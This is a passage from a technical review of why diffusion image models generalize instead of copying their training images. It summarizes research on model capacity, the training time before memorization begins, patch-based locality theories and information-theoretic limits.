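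Both solutions have a higher loss than the full memorizer. The generalizing denoiser knows the clusters but has not stored the individual points, so it cannot fully separate a point's own deviation from the noise. At noise level σ, its extra loss is approximately

d·s²σ² / (s² + σ²)

The partly memorizing denoiser stores M of the n points. For a stored point it does as well as the full memorizer. For any other it returns a wrong point from the same cluster, at a squared error between ds² and 2ds². Its extra loss is therefore

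C·(1 − M/n)·d·s²

with C between 1 and 2. Setting the two equal gives the crossover:

M*/n = 1 − σ² / (C·(s² + σ²))

With n = 200, d = 50, s = 1, C = 2 and σ = 0.4, the generalizing denoiser has an extra loss of 6.9. A denoiser that stores 180 points has an extra loss of 10, and one that stores 190 has an extra loss of 5, so storing and generalizing give equal loss at about 186 stored points. Raising σ to 1 lowers this crossover to 150. Since training covers all noise levels together, the overall prediction is a weighted average over them.

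Buchanan and colleagues tested this in 64 settings, with 50 to 200 training points, 30 to 60 dimensions and 3 to 12 clusters. In each setting they trained 20 models of different sizes, all initialized with their centres on training points and almost no width. This initialization favours copying, but the smaller models moved away from it during training and generalized. As the model size M increased, the models changed rapidly from generalizing to copying, and half the outputs were copies when M was about four fifths of the number of training points, n. Models trained on a small artificial dataset of randomly coloured clothing pictures showed a similar transition.

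The fit is close, with a mean squared error in M/n of at most 0.0002, including on settings held out from the fit. But the weighting of the noise levels was fitted to the observed transitions. The weighting used in training concentrates on the lowest noise levels, where the formula puts the crossover close to n. Since s was 1 throughout, the formula gives the same fraction in all 64 settings for any single weighting. The experiment confirms that the fraction is constant across different numbers of points, dimensions and clusters, but its value of four fifths comes from the fit.

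### Networks that are large enough to copy

The crossover applies to models too small to store their whole training set. Many image generators may be large enough to store theirs. Gu and colleagues' widest network had 219 million parameters and memorized about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Those images contain 15 million pixel values, so the network had about 14 parameters for each value. If parameters were simply storage space, it should have memorized far more images.

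In another experiment that supports this, they gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images its own label as an extra input, and within 12,000 passes through the data more than 65 percent of outputs were copies. Without labels, no outputs were copies over the same period. The labels add some parameters, but the network was otherwise the same, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain why it copied nothing without them.

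*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports on models with about 500 million parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Even the largest of these training sets has only about 50 million pixel values, so the models had ample room to memorize the images. They still learned to make new images before they began to copy the training images. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) concludes from such cases that capacity alone cannot explain generalization.

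Model size also affects when copying starts, a point Bonnaire and colleagues call the memorization time. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), a network of width 4,096 reached more than 95 percent memorization within 4,000 passes through the data, while one of width 256 barely reached 10 percent after 100,000. Gu and colleagues' figure of 1,000 images for their basic model therefore applies to a training run of 40,000 passes, and a longer run might raise it.

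## Training time

A network large enough to store its whole training set first learns to make new images, and starts to copy training images only after much more training. This delay is longer when there are more training images. If training stops before copying starts, the model makes new images, even though the same network would copy if training continued.

### When good images appear and when copies do

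Bonnaire and colleagues measured both times on CelebA faces, which they cropped to 32 by 32 pixels and converted to grey. Their training sets ranged from 128 to 32,768 faces, and their main U-Net had 4 million parameters. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent, which at each step computes the loss on a random batch of images and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. At 40 points during each run, they generated 10,000 images, computed the FID against test faces and counted copies by the one-third rule.

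The FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared later, after about 300 steps for every image in the set. The safe window between the two therefore grows with the dataset:

| Training images | Good images from | Copies from | Length of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100,000 steps | about 307,000 steps | about 207,000 steps |
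| 32,768 | 100,000 steps | about 9.8 million steps | about 9.7 million steps |

With around 330 training images, copying starts as soon as the images become good, so there is no window in which the model produces good images without copying. In one run with 1,024 faces, the model produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47 percent of its outputs were copies at 1.62 million steps. The figure for 32,768 images is less certain because that run ended at 11 million steps, only a little past the expected onset of copying, and its training and test losses were still close together.

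In the other runs, the training and test losses fell together at first. Then the training loss kept falling while the test loss rose. The time at which they diverged was also proportional to the number of training images, and it always came somewhat before the first copies, because a network has to overfit considerably before it reproduces training images.

The team found that doubling the width of the U-Net halved both the training time needed to make good images and the time before copying began, across widths from 16 to 64 channels (1 to 16 million parameters). A network of width 64 would thus make good images after about 47,000 steps and start copying after about 150 steps per image in the training set. Because the ratio between the two times stays the same, the dataset size at which they coincide hardly depends on the width, at least in this range.

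Bonnaire and colleagues summarize their results in a diagram with dataset size on one axis and number of parameters on the other. It has three regions:

- With few images, the model memorizes, and even early stopping is of little use.
- With very many images, the network cannot represent the empirical score and never copies, however long training lasts. This is the capacity limit discussed in the previous section.
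- In between, the network could memorize but has a window in which it does not. Bonnaire and colleagues call this dynamical regularization.

The longer a diffusion model trains, the more training images it needs to avoid copying them. If copying begins at 300 steps per image, a run of 100,000 steps needs more than about 330 images to avoid it, and a run of 800,000 steps needs about 2,700. The team expects this number to level off at the model's capacity limit if training continues forever, but did not measure that limit for its U-Nets.

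### Why the network learns individual images last

At low noise, the empirical score consists of a smooth part, close to the true score, and a sharp correction around each training image that points toward that image. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before jagged ones, a tendency called spectral bias. Bonnaire and colleagues show how this leads to two separate times in a model simple enough to solve.

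The model is a two-layer network. The first layer uses fixed random weights to compute p features of the noisy image. The second combines these features into a score, and training adjusts only this layer's weights. The data are n points drawn from a single Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. In *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, George, Veiga and Macris (2025) had already calculated this model's errors at the end of training. Bonnaire and colleagues studied how the model changes during training.

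Because the output is linear in the trained weights, the loss is a quadratic function of them. It has the shape of a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. The steepness in each direction is proportional to an eigenvalue λ of a p-by-p matrix, which records how pairs of features vary together over the noisy training images. With a small learning rate, the remaining distance to the minimum in that direction shrinks over training time τ as

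exp(−cλτ)

where c is the same for all directions. The time needed is therefore proportional to 1/λ. By the time training has covered 99 percent of the distance in one direction, it has covered less than 5 percent in a direction whose eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller.

The rest of the calculation finds the eigenvalues. If the network has many more features than there are images, and there are many more images than dimensions, they form separate groups:

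| How many | Approximate size | Time to learn | Effect on the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | p/d | independent of n | training and test loss both fall |
| n | p/n | proportional to n | training loss falls, test loss rises |
| the other p − n − d | much smaller | irrelevant | none |

The eigenvalue sizes leave out constant factors. The d large eigenvalues correspond to the smooth part of the score, which is nearly the same for any sample from the cloud. The n smaller ones correspond to the part that depends on the specific training points. With ten times as many training points, the smooth part takes the same time to learn, while the point-specific part takes ten times as long.

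Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart give a more intuitive version of the argument in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*. The correction around one training image matters only for noisy versions of that image, and those make up just 1/n of the training data. Its influence on the parameters is diluted accordingly. For very wide networks whose internal features barely change, they show that the time to fit the correction completely grows at least in proportion to

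n / σ^ν

where σ is the noise level. The exponent ν is 2 for random features and 1 for wide networks with the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. In experiments with small ReLU networks, the onset of overfitting followed the predicted dependence on both n and σ. This was still true when the team initialized the networks so that their features did change during training.

The network therefore takes longer to memorize at lower noise levels. This agrees with Dodson and colleagues' finding that a network can copy training images while still being far from the empirical score at low noise. However, the derivation assumes that the noise is much smaller than the distance between training images, while Dodson and colleagues found that the middle noise levels determine whether an output is a copy. The theory thus explains why overfitting is delayed at low noise, but the evidence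 that copying is delayed in proportion to n is mainly experimental.

### The same delay in other models

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart found experimental support independently of Bonnaire and colleagues, and each team learned of the other's results only after finishing its own work. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* covers larger networks, colour images and text.

Its main models had about 500 million parameters and trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The team used Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent. The training and validation losses again split at a time roughly proportional to the number of images. By the end of training, the share of copies ranged from 1 percent for the largest set to 100 percent for the smaller ones. With 16,384 images, stopping at the split gave an FID of 5.4 and no copies.

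The team also tested the law by fitting it to training sets of at most 2,048 images and extrapolating to 16,384. The predicted onset was within 12 percent of the measured one. This is better evidence than a straight line fitted to all the points afterwards, although a factor of eight is small compared with the step to a dataset of billions of images.

When Stable Diffusion 2.1 was fine-tuned on subsets of up to 8,192 captioned images, the training time before memorization began was also proportional to the size of the subset. After 8,192 steps, the outputs were about as similar to their nearest training images as the training images were to one another. After 262,144 steps, the similarity had doubled. A text model with 165 million parameters that generates by filling in masked characters showed the same delay on sets of 64 to 1,024 short Wikipedia passages.

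Another experiment repeated the comparison of two networks trained on separate sets of faces, this time using 2,048 faces per set and comparing the networks during training. Before memorization began, the two networks generated nearly identical pictures from the same noise. Afterwards, their outputs diverged as each network's pictures became more like its own training images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had originally found such agreement only with far more images, because they compared the networks at the end of a long training run. A small dataset can also produce it if training stops early enough.

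Stopping training early prevents copying, but it cannot make up for too little data. The team showed this with strings from an artificial grammar, where a program can check whether an output obeys every rule. Learning all the rules of one such grammar takes about 4,096 training strings. A model trained on 16,384 strings produced mostly valid new strings well before it began to copy. With only 256 training strings, the model produced valid outputs only once it was copying. Before that, its outputs were new but mostly invalid. Before copying began, the two face networks similarly produced pictures whose features were locally plausible but did not form a consistent face.

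### More noise draws make copying easier

Longer training also pairs each image with more random draws of noise. Bonnaire and colleagues' theory averages over all possible noise from the start, so it cannot separate the effect of more draws from the effect of longer training. George and colleagues studied the effect of draws by fixing the number per image, m, and calculating where training ends for m = 1 and for infinitely many draws.

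If the network has fewer features than there are training images, it cannot represent the empirical score, and extra draws only help it estimate the true score more accurately. If it has more features than images, extra draws bring it closer to the empirical score. At low noise, the error on new data was at least a hundred times larger with infinitely many draws than with one.

They then tested this on U-Nets trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of clothing. For each run they drew m noise samples in advance and reused them for a fixed 4,000 passes through the data. Networks large enough to memorize copied more when m was larger, and the same happened with handwritten digits. So part of what looks like an effect of training time may come from the growing number of noise draws. The two are hard to separate in an ordinary run, which draws new noise at every step.

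### What changes the onset

Marion and Wu examined several influences in one study, training class-conditional U-Nets on subsets of CIFAR-10 and varying one setting at a time. They defined the onset as the moment when the test loss separates from the training loss, so it marks the start of overfitting and comes somewhat before the first copies. They judged image quality by the sliced Wasserstein distance, another measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, and took the best value before the onset.

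| Increased setting | Range | Onset, in training steps | Best quality before onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,048 to 16,384 | later, in proportion | better |
| Parameters | 3 to 201 million | sooner | better |
| Batch size | 16 to 128 | sooner, in inverse proportion | worse |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.0004 | later than inverse proportion predicts | better |

More training images and more parameters both improve quality, but they shift the onset of memorization in opposite directions. Marion and Wu conclude that a single ratio of model size to dataset size cannot explain the results.

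The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. At the higher rates, the onset of memorization came later than it would have if the rate affected only the speed of training, in which case doubling it would halve the time to the onset. *Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025), which Marion and Wu summarize, gives a theoretical reason to expect large learning rates to reduce memorization. Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size. In a simple bowl with curvature λ, each step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. At η = 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so the steps overshoot but still converge. At a curvature of 25, it is −1.5, and each step lands further away than the last. The minimum at the empirical score is typically very sharp, so a large enough learning rate keeps training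 from settling there.

This theory describes the states in which training can end, but in the CIFAR-10 experiments the benefits of a large learning rate appeared well before training reached any final state. The highest rate that still allowed stable training delayed overfitting but did not prevent it. Marion and Wu consider the effect of the learning rate during training an open theoretical problem.

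They had also predicted that the FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance would fall until the onset of memorization and then rise. Instead, both measures fell, rose and then fell again, which none of the theories had led them to expect. During the intermediate phase, the network had a low training loss but still generated images far from the source distribution. Ordinary overfitting cannot be the reason, because the same rise and fall appeared whether they compared the outputs with training images or with test images.

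One possible explanation was that the network learns coarse structure and fine detail at different speeds. Marion and Wu split the losses by noise level to test this and found no clear pattern. They point out that a similar double descent is visible in Bonnaire and colleagues' FID curves, especially for 1,024 faces, but did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet. The effect remains unexplained, but it means that a model can get worse for a while and then recover, so the first rise in FID is not a reliable signal that copying has begun.

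### Steps or passes through the data

In Marion and Wu's experiments, doubling the batch size halved the number of training steps before memorization began. Because each step used twice as many images, memorization began after the same number of passes through the training set. This suggests that a network begins to memorize after it has seen each image a certain number of times.

Bonnaire and colleagues reject the explanation that only the number of passes through the data matters. They trained U-Nets on 128 to 512 faces and used the entire training set as the batch, so each step was one pass. The step at which copying began was still proportional to the number of images, whereas it would have been the same for all of these sets if only the number of passes mattered. At 300 steps per image, the network would see each face about 38,000 times before copying from a set of 128, and about 154,000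 times before copying from a set of 512. They found the same proportionality with full batches of up to 4,096 synthetic points from two Gaussian clusters.

The two findings agree when the batch size is fixed, because doubling the dataset then doubles both the number of steps in a pass and the number of steps to the onset. They contradict each other if both are meant to hold at every batch size. Under Marion and Wu's rule, the number of steps to the onset is proportional to the dataset size divided by the batch size, so it is constant for full batches. Bonnaire and colleagues instead observed a fourfold increase from 128 to 512 images.

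A third result supports Bonnaire and colleagues. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, small networks with one hidden layer, trained on 128 points, began to overfit after the same number of steps whether each batch contained 8 points or all 128. But these networks learned the score at only one noise level, and they are much less like a working image generator than the U-Nets in the other two studies.

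The contradiction may come from the range of batch sizes. Marion and Wu's batches held at most 128 images from sets of at least 2,048. Gradients from such small batches are noisy, so a larger batch may make each step more useful. Once the batch covers most of the dataset, little noise is left and adding images may no longer help. The number of passes through the data would then matter for small batches and the number of steps for large ones. This would reconcile the two U-Net studies but would not explain the results from small networks, where even batches of 8 made no difference. The optimizer could also explain the contradiction, because Marion and Wu trained with Adam, while Bonnaire and colleagues trained their U-Nets with plain gradient descent. Training one U-Net with one optimizer and varying the batch size from 16 images to the full set would show whether batch size or the optimizer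 is responsible.

### How much training time explains

Marion and Wu argue that the question of why large diffusion models do not memorize is largely resolved. The training time at which memorization begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so with a large enough dataset no reasonable training run reaches it. They want researchers to study what the model learns before that point.

The arithmetic supports the training-time explanation. At 300 steps per image, a model trained on two billion images would start reproducing them only after 600 billion steps. The figure of 300 comes from one small network trained with one optimizer, and could easily be wrong by a large factor for a text-to-image model. But even if it were a thousand times too high, reproduction would start only after 600 million steps. Training time also explains why networks with ample capacity to memorize their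 training set still make new images first, which the capacity explanation does not.

It is harder to show that training time keeps the largest models from memorizing their training images, because limited capacity would do so too. The widest network in Gu and colleagues' experiments memorized about one image per 44,000 parameters. At that rate, memorizing two billion images would take nearly 90 trillion parameters, though this estimate is rough because Gu and colleagues' count depends on how long they trained. Both explanations predict that a model trained on billions of images will not copy most of them, and the experiments that distinguish between them used at most tens of thousands of images. Marion and Wu say it is unclear whether all their findings carry over to larger models and datasets.

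They also used only U-Nets, so their experiments cannot rule out an important role for the architecture. Gu and colleagues found a large difference in copying even between two standard versions of the U-Net. The theory of training time also depends on the architecture, because it assumes that the network learns smooth functions first. The strength of this bias and the kind of smoothness it favors vary with the network's design, so architecture and training time are largely parts of the same explanation.

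Conditioning also matters. Gu and colleagues caused copying by giving every image its own label, which a rule based only on the number of images would not have predicted. The captions of a text-to-image model can be nearly as specific as such labels.

The strongest reason for caution is that the memorization time describes an average over the training set. Bonnaire and colleagues detect it from the share of copies among 10,000 outputs, and the other two teams from the average loss. If a model reproduced a particular photograph once in every 100,000 outputs, a sample of 10,000 would miss it about 90 percent of the time, and a single memorized image among thousands barely changes the average loss. A model may also begin to memorize some images much earlier than others. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* argues that a model learns each image slowly because the image makes up only 1/n of the data.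 By that argument, a model should learn an image that occurs a hundred times in the training set roughly a hundred times sooner. Stable Diffusion can reproduce particular photographs even though, by the average rule, its training ended long before memorization should have begun.

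## What the network learns instead of the training images

Diffusion networks make sensible new pictures, and networks trained on different photographs make nearly the same ones. The functions they learn must therefore differ from the empirical score in a systematic way, since an arbitrary difference could produce almost anything, including a function that turns noise into blur. The most detailed account of this difference comes from limiting how much of the noisy image each pixel's estimate can depend on.

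### Denoising one patch at a time

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from two properties of convolutional networks. The first is locality, which means that the estimate for one pixel depends only on a patch around it, because each layer computes an output value from a small neighbourhood of its input. The second is equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because each layer applies the same weights everywhere. They then work out which denoiser has the lowest training loss among all those with one or both properties.

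With equivariance alone, the best denoiser can generate only shifted copies of training images. With locality alone, it can combine patches from different training images, but each patch must stay in its original position. With both properties, it can place a patch from any position in any training image anywhere in the new image.

To write this denoiser down, let x_p be the patch of the noisy image centred on pixel p. Let u₁ to u_M be all the patches of the same size in the training images, and let c_j be the central pixel of patch u_j. The estimate for pixel p is

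D_p(x; σ) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_M c_M

w_j = exp(−‖x_p − u_j‖² / 2σ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖x_p − u_k‖² / 2σ²)

The denoiser compares the noisy patch with every training patch and averages their central pixels, giving the closest patches the most weight. This is the formula for the empirical score with patches in place of whole images, but each pixel has its own set of weights. The patches around two distant pixels do not overlap, so the two pixels need not match the same training image.

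The feedback that pulls a whole picture towards one training image now pulls each patch towards a training patch. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if generation settles, every pixel of the finished picture equals the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles the patch around it. They call such a picture a locally consistent patch mosaic.

Their smallest example has two training images, one entirely black and one entirely white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. If black is −1 and white is +1, the formula reduces to

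D_p = tanh(S / σ²)

where S is the sum of the nine noisy values in the patch. The exact empirical denoiser has the same form, but its S is the sum over the whole image. Every pixel then has the same estimate, and the whole picture turns black or white. With patches, S might be 2 in one region and −3 in another. At σ = 2 the estimates there are 0.46 and −0.64, so one region moves towards white and the other towards black.

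The only rule for a finished picture is that each pixel must have the majority colour of the 3-by-3 patch around it. A black stripe one pixel wide on a white background breaks this rule, because six of the nine pixels in the patch around each black pixel are white. A stripe two pixels wide obeys it. On a 32-by-32 picture whose edges wrap around, there are about 4.9 million ways to arrange vertical stripes at least two pixels wide. Two training images therefore allow millions of new pictures from vertical stripes alone. A later section discusses whether a mosaic made from real photographs counts as a copy of them.

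### Predicting individual pictures

Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula by giving it and a trained network the same starting noise, then comparing the two finished pictures pixel by pixel. They measured agreement by r², which is 1 for a perfect match, and took the median over 100 starting noise samples. One of the formula's settings, the patch size at each noise level, came from the trained network. Patches are large at the start of generation and shrink to 3 by 3 pixels for the last few steps.

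| Network and training data | Patch formula | Exact empirical score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, CelebA faces | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| ResNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| ResNet, MNIST digits | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| U-Net, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| U-Net, Fashion-MNIST | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| U-Net with self-attention, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The ResNet is a plain stack of eight convolutional layers, and its estimate for a pixel can depend on at most a 17-by-17 patch. The CIFAR-10 results are much stronger evidence than the high values on Fashion-MNIST, where pictures of single garments on a plain background resemble one another anyway and even the empirical score reaches 0.80. Taking the patch sizes from the network does not undermine the CIFAR-10 results, since one number per noise level cannot encode the contents of a hundred different pictures.

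For faces, the formula that allows patches only from the same position predicted the U-Net's images better than the equivariant formula did, with an r² of 0.90 against 0.85. The U-Net's receptive field covers the whole image, so the network can use the position of each pixel, and in CelebA the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place. The ResNet cannot use position in the middle of the image, and its faces are visibly less structured.

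The patch formula also explains a well-known flaw of image generators. The networks trained on Fashion-MNIST sometimes made trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so whether a region becomes a sleeve depends only on the few pixels around it, not on how many sleeves the image already has.

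Self-attention layers, which many image generators include, let each part of the image affect every other part. This breaks the assumption of locality, and the median r² drops to 0.77. In the most common type of result, the network with attention produced a recognizable object, often against a smoothed background, where the formula produced a similar but less coherent mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli leave a quantitative theory of attention to future work.

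*Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to expect purely local denoising to fall short. It divides generation into an early phase, when the image is still essentially noise, and a late phase, when the image has the structure of the data. Local denoisers can work in both phases but must fail in a narrow transition between them, which experiments on MNIST located. Attention may matter most during the transition, though the experiments with attention did not test this.

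### Waves that follow the contours

Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe the learned function without referring to training patches at all. They take one noisy image y and calculate how the denoised result responds to small changes in it. This gives a matrix, the Jacobian, whose eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on are patterns the size of the image. Their networks have no additive constants, so the denoised image is a sum of these patterns:

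D(y) = λ₁⟨y, e₁⟩e₁ + λ₂⟨y, e₂⟩e₂ + …

The bracket ⟨y, e₁⟩ is the strength of pattern e₁ in the noisy image, and λ₁ is the fraction of it that the denoiser keeps. Keeping a fraction of each pattern in this way is called shrinkage. If a pattern has strength c in the clean image, the best fraction to keep is c² / (c² + σ²). At σ = 0.15, this is 98 percent for a pattern of strength 1 and 10 percent for one of strength 0.05. Shrinkage works well when a few patterns make up nearly all of the image, because the denoiser can then discard the rest along with most of the noise.

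A trained network adapts the patterns to each image, whereas older denoising methods often fix them in advance. In a denoiser trained on 100,000 faces, Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that the patterns were waves running along the contours of the face and across its smooth areas, with finer waves for smaller λ. They call these patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. Such patterns suit photographs, which consist largely of smooth areas separated by edges.

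To find out whether the patterns come from the photographs or the network, the team trained networks on artificial images. Some of these images showed smooth regions with smooth boundaries. Mathematicians already knew that a basis of this kind is close to optimal for such images, and the networks' error on them fell with the noise level at nearly the best possible rate.

This kind of basis is wrong for another dataset, 100,000 pictures of a single disk. The pictures varied only in the position and size of the disk and the brightness of the disk and background, so five numbers describe each one. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps the five patterns that correspond to changes in those numbers and removes everything else. The network kept those five patterns, but it also kept waves along the edge of the disk and across the background. It kept more of these waves as the noise fell, so its error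 was higher than the best denoiser's. The extra waves don't correspond to any variation in the data, which is good evidence that they come from the network.

The team also scrambled the pixels of every face photograph in the same way. This loses no information, since anyone who knows the rearrangement can undo it, but it separates neighbouring pixels. The network performed substantially worse on the scrambled faces than on the originals.

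### Whether locality comes from the network or the images

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that locality comes from the photographs, although the scrambled faces suggest that it is built into the network. They start with the best linear denoiser, which depends only on the mean and covariance of the data and has nothing built in to favour nearby pixels. In ordinary photographs, neighbouring pixels vary together, so this denoiser relies mainly on the neighbours when it estimates a pixel. As the noise falls, the pixel's own value becomes more reliable, so the denoiser uses a smaller neighbourhood, as a trained network does.

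Researchers added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, in the same place but in a random colour each time. This made the pixels within the W vary together, including those far apart. They then trained a U-Net on the altered images and mapped which input pixels affected its estimate. At low noise, a W appeared in the map. A convolutional network can therefore learn to use distant pixels when the data make them useful. On centred faces, too, the estimate for a pixel near one eye depended on pixels around the other.

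Lukoianov and colleagues then replaced the square patches in the formula with sets of pixels chosen from the covariance of the data. They compared several formulas with a standard U-Net whose attention layers they had removed. The table gives the average r² over 128 pictures. A negative value means the formula predicts worse than a constant would.

| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ faces | MNIST digits |
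|---|---|---|---|
| Exact empirical score | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Best linear denoiser | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net, different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's formula scored 0.30 on CIFAR-10, far below the 0.90 that they reported for their own U-Net. Among other differences in set-up, Kamb and Ganguli left out normalization layers because these could carry information across the image, and they used up to 150 steps to generate the networks' pictures, while Lukoianov and colleagues used 10. The patch formula seems to be very accurate for networks designed to be local and much less accurate for a standard U-Net. The last row also shows that even the best formula scores well below a second copy of the network, so much remains unexplained.

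*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2024) compares the estimates of four networks already trained on CIFAR-10, including two transformers, with those of the exact empirical denoiser. All four networks were close to the denoiser at very low and very high noise, but departed from it in similar ways at noise levels between about 0.3 and 10. These are roughly the middle levels that determine whether an output is a copy.

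Denoising patch by patch noticeably raises a network's training loss only at intermediate noise levels. At very low noise, a small patch of a noisy training image is enough to identify the image it came from, so denoising from the patch gives the same result as denoising from the whole image. At very high noise, the results agree again because neither the patch nor the whole image makes any training image more likely than the others. Niedoba and colleagues assembled a denoiser from patches, and its pictures had the same overall structure as the networks' pictures, but with visible artefacts. Their average SSCD similarity to the networks' pictures was 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the exact empirical denoiser.

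The statistics of the images cannot fully explain locality, because the empirical denoiser is computed from the same photographs and its estimate for a pixel depends on every other pixel. Something else must lead the network to a simpler function, plausibly its tendency to learn smooth functions first. The W experiment shows that the data determine which pixels are useful. The scrambled faces, and the difference between the ResNet and the U-Net on CelebA, show that the architecture affects how well a network can use those pixels. The revised abstract by Lukoianov and colleagues describes the architecture's main role as capturing the locality already present in the data, which is compatible with both findings.

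### Diffusion transformers

Diffusion transformers (DiTs) are the best test of this conclusion. A DiT cuts the image into small squares and uses attention to let every square affect every other, so its design doesn't force it to work locally. Yet Lukoianov and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 a DiT relied on nearly the same neighbourhoods as a U-Net. The four networks that Niedoba and colleagues found making the same errors also included a DiT.

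In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) also used patch formulas to predict the pictures that networks generate. They compared the predictions with pictures from DiTs and those from U-Nets with attention, on four datasets. Agreement peaked after 10 to 30 passes through the data, with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93, and then slowly declined. At the peak, networks trained on separate halves of a dataset also produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise, whichever architecture they used.

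For transformers, locality describes an early stage of training. The later decline in r² means that the networks go on to learn something that patches do not capture. This could be the coherent objects that attention makes possible, but a network that had begun to memorize would also move away from the patch formula, and the decline alone cannot distinguish the two.

### How much information identifies a training image

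Locality prevents copying by limiting how much information each estimate uses. Hunt and colleagues formalize this with Bayesian information restricted diffusion (BIRD) models. These models make the best possible estimate of each pixel from the training set and that pixel's own partial observation of the noisy image. The observation can be a patch, but the theory also allows other restrictions.

Picking one image out of N requires an amount of information equal to the natural logarithm of N, or 10.8 for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Mutual information, written I, measures on the same scale how much the observation reveals on average about the clean image. The rule is

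I > ln N: the model memorizes

I < ln N: the model generalizes

More noise or a smaller patch lowers I, and a larger training set raises ln N.

If pixel values vary independently with standard deviation s, a patch containing m values has

I = (m / 2) · ln(1 + s² / σ²)

When the patch is the whole image, setting I equal to ln N gives the earlier formula for the collapse of the empirical score. A smaller patch delays collapse. The next table applies the formula to 50,000 colour images with s = 0.5, using square patches with an odd number of pixels per side.

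| Noise level σ | Largest patch that stays below ln N |
|---|---|
| 4 | 21 × 21 |
| 2 | 9 × 9 |
| 1 | 5 × 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 × 3 |
| 0.25 | 1 × 1 |

The patch must therefore shrink as the noise falls, as it does in trained networks. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs carry overlapping information, so the limit on patch size is looser in practice. Hunt and colleagues find that both the patch formulas and networks early in training stay close to this limit throughout generation. A much smaller patch would avoid memorization but lose information that helps remove noise.

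The theory also suggests why larger pictures do not need impossibly large datasets. In natural images, coarse variation is much stronger than fine variation, and the strength at spatial frequency k falls roughly as k^(−2−ε), with ε between about 0.1 and 0.3. For a picture with L pixels per side, Hunt and colleagues calculate that the number of training images must grow exponentially in L^ε rather than in the number of pixels, which grows as L². At ε = 0.2, doubling the side length raises L^ε by only 15 percent. This agrees qualitatively with Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiments on picture size.

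In experiments with 5-by-5 patches on artificial data, the transition occurred where the theory predicted. The test is looser for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, because Hunt and colleagues could calculate only an upper bound on the information. The rule also doesn't account for training time. It describes when a patch formula would memorize, and applies to a trained network only while the network still resembles that formula.

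### Learning the surface before the points

*Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Shen, Hsieh and He, 2026) uses the geometry of the data to explain how a model can make good new images. It assumes that realistic images lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, or manifold. To make a convincing new image, a model has to produce one that lies on this surface, but it does not need to have learned exactly how common each kind of image is. The paper proves that a model can learn the surface from fewer images than it would need to learn the full distribution.

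They analyze generation in two stages. At moderate and high noise, the noised training set is a good approximation of the noised source, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. At low noise, the denoiser only has to move the image to the nearest point on the surface. For this it needs the shape of the surface, which many training images together help determine, rather than the position of any single image. The two stages together produce a new point on the surface, usually some distance from every training image.

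Shen and colleagues measure success by coverage, the smallest distance within which every point on the surface has an image the model can produce. For the training images themselves, this distance shrinks as N^(−1/k). For the diffusion model it shrinks as N^(−β/4k), where β measures the smoothness of the surface, so the model does better when β is above 4. If k is 30, β is 12 and N is 50,000, the distances are 0.70 and 0.34, leaving out constants, so the model fills gaps between the training images. It may still produce some kinds of picture too often and others too rarely.

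In the accompanying experiments, the learned score soon pointed toward the surface, while copying appeared only later. This fits the training-time results. But the proof assumes that at low noise the network belongs to a class of functions chosen partly to match this observed behaviour, so it does not explain why real networks behave that way. The disk images are a useful check because their surface is known and has five dimensions. The network trained on them kept extra waves that led away from the surface, and kept more of them at low noise. Real networks can evidently learn the surface well enough to make new images, but not as cleanly as the theory assumes.

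### Noise in the training target

Randomness in the training target may also explain why the network doesn't learn the empirical score exactly. Each training example pairs one noisy image with the clean image it came from, and the weighted average that the empirical formula gives emerges only over many examples.

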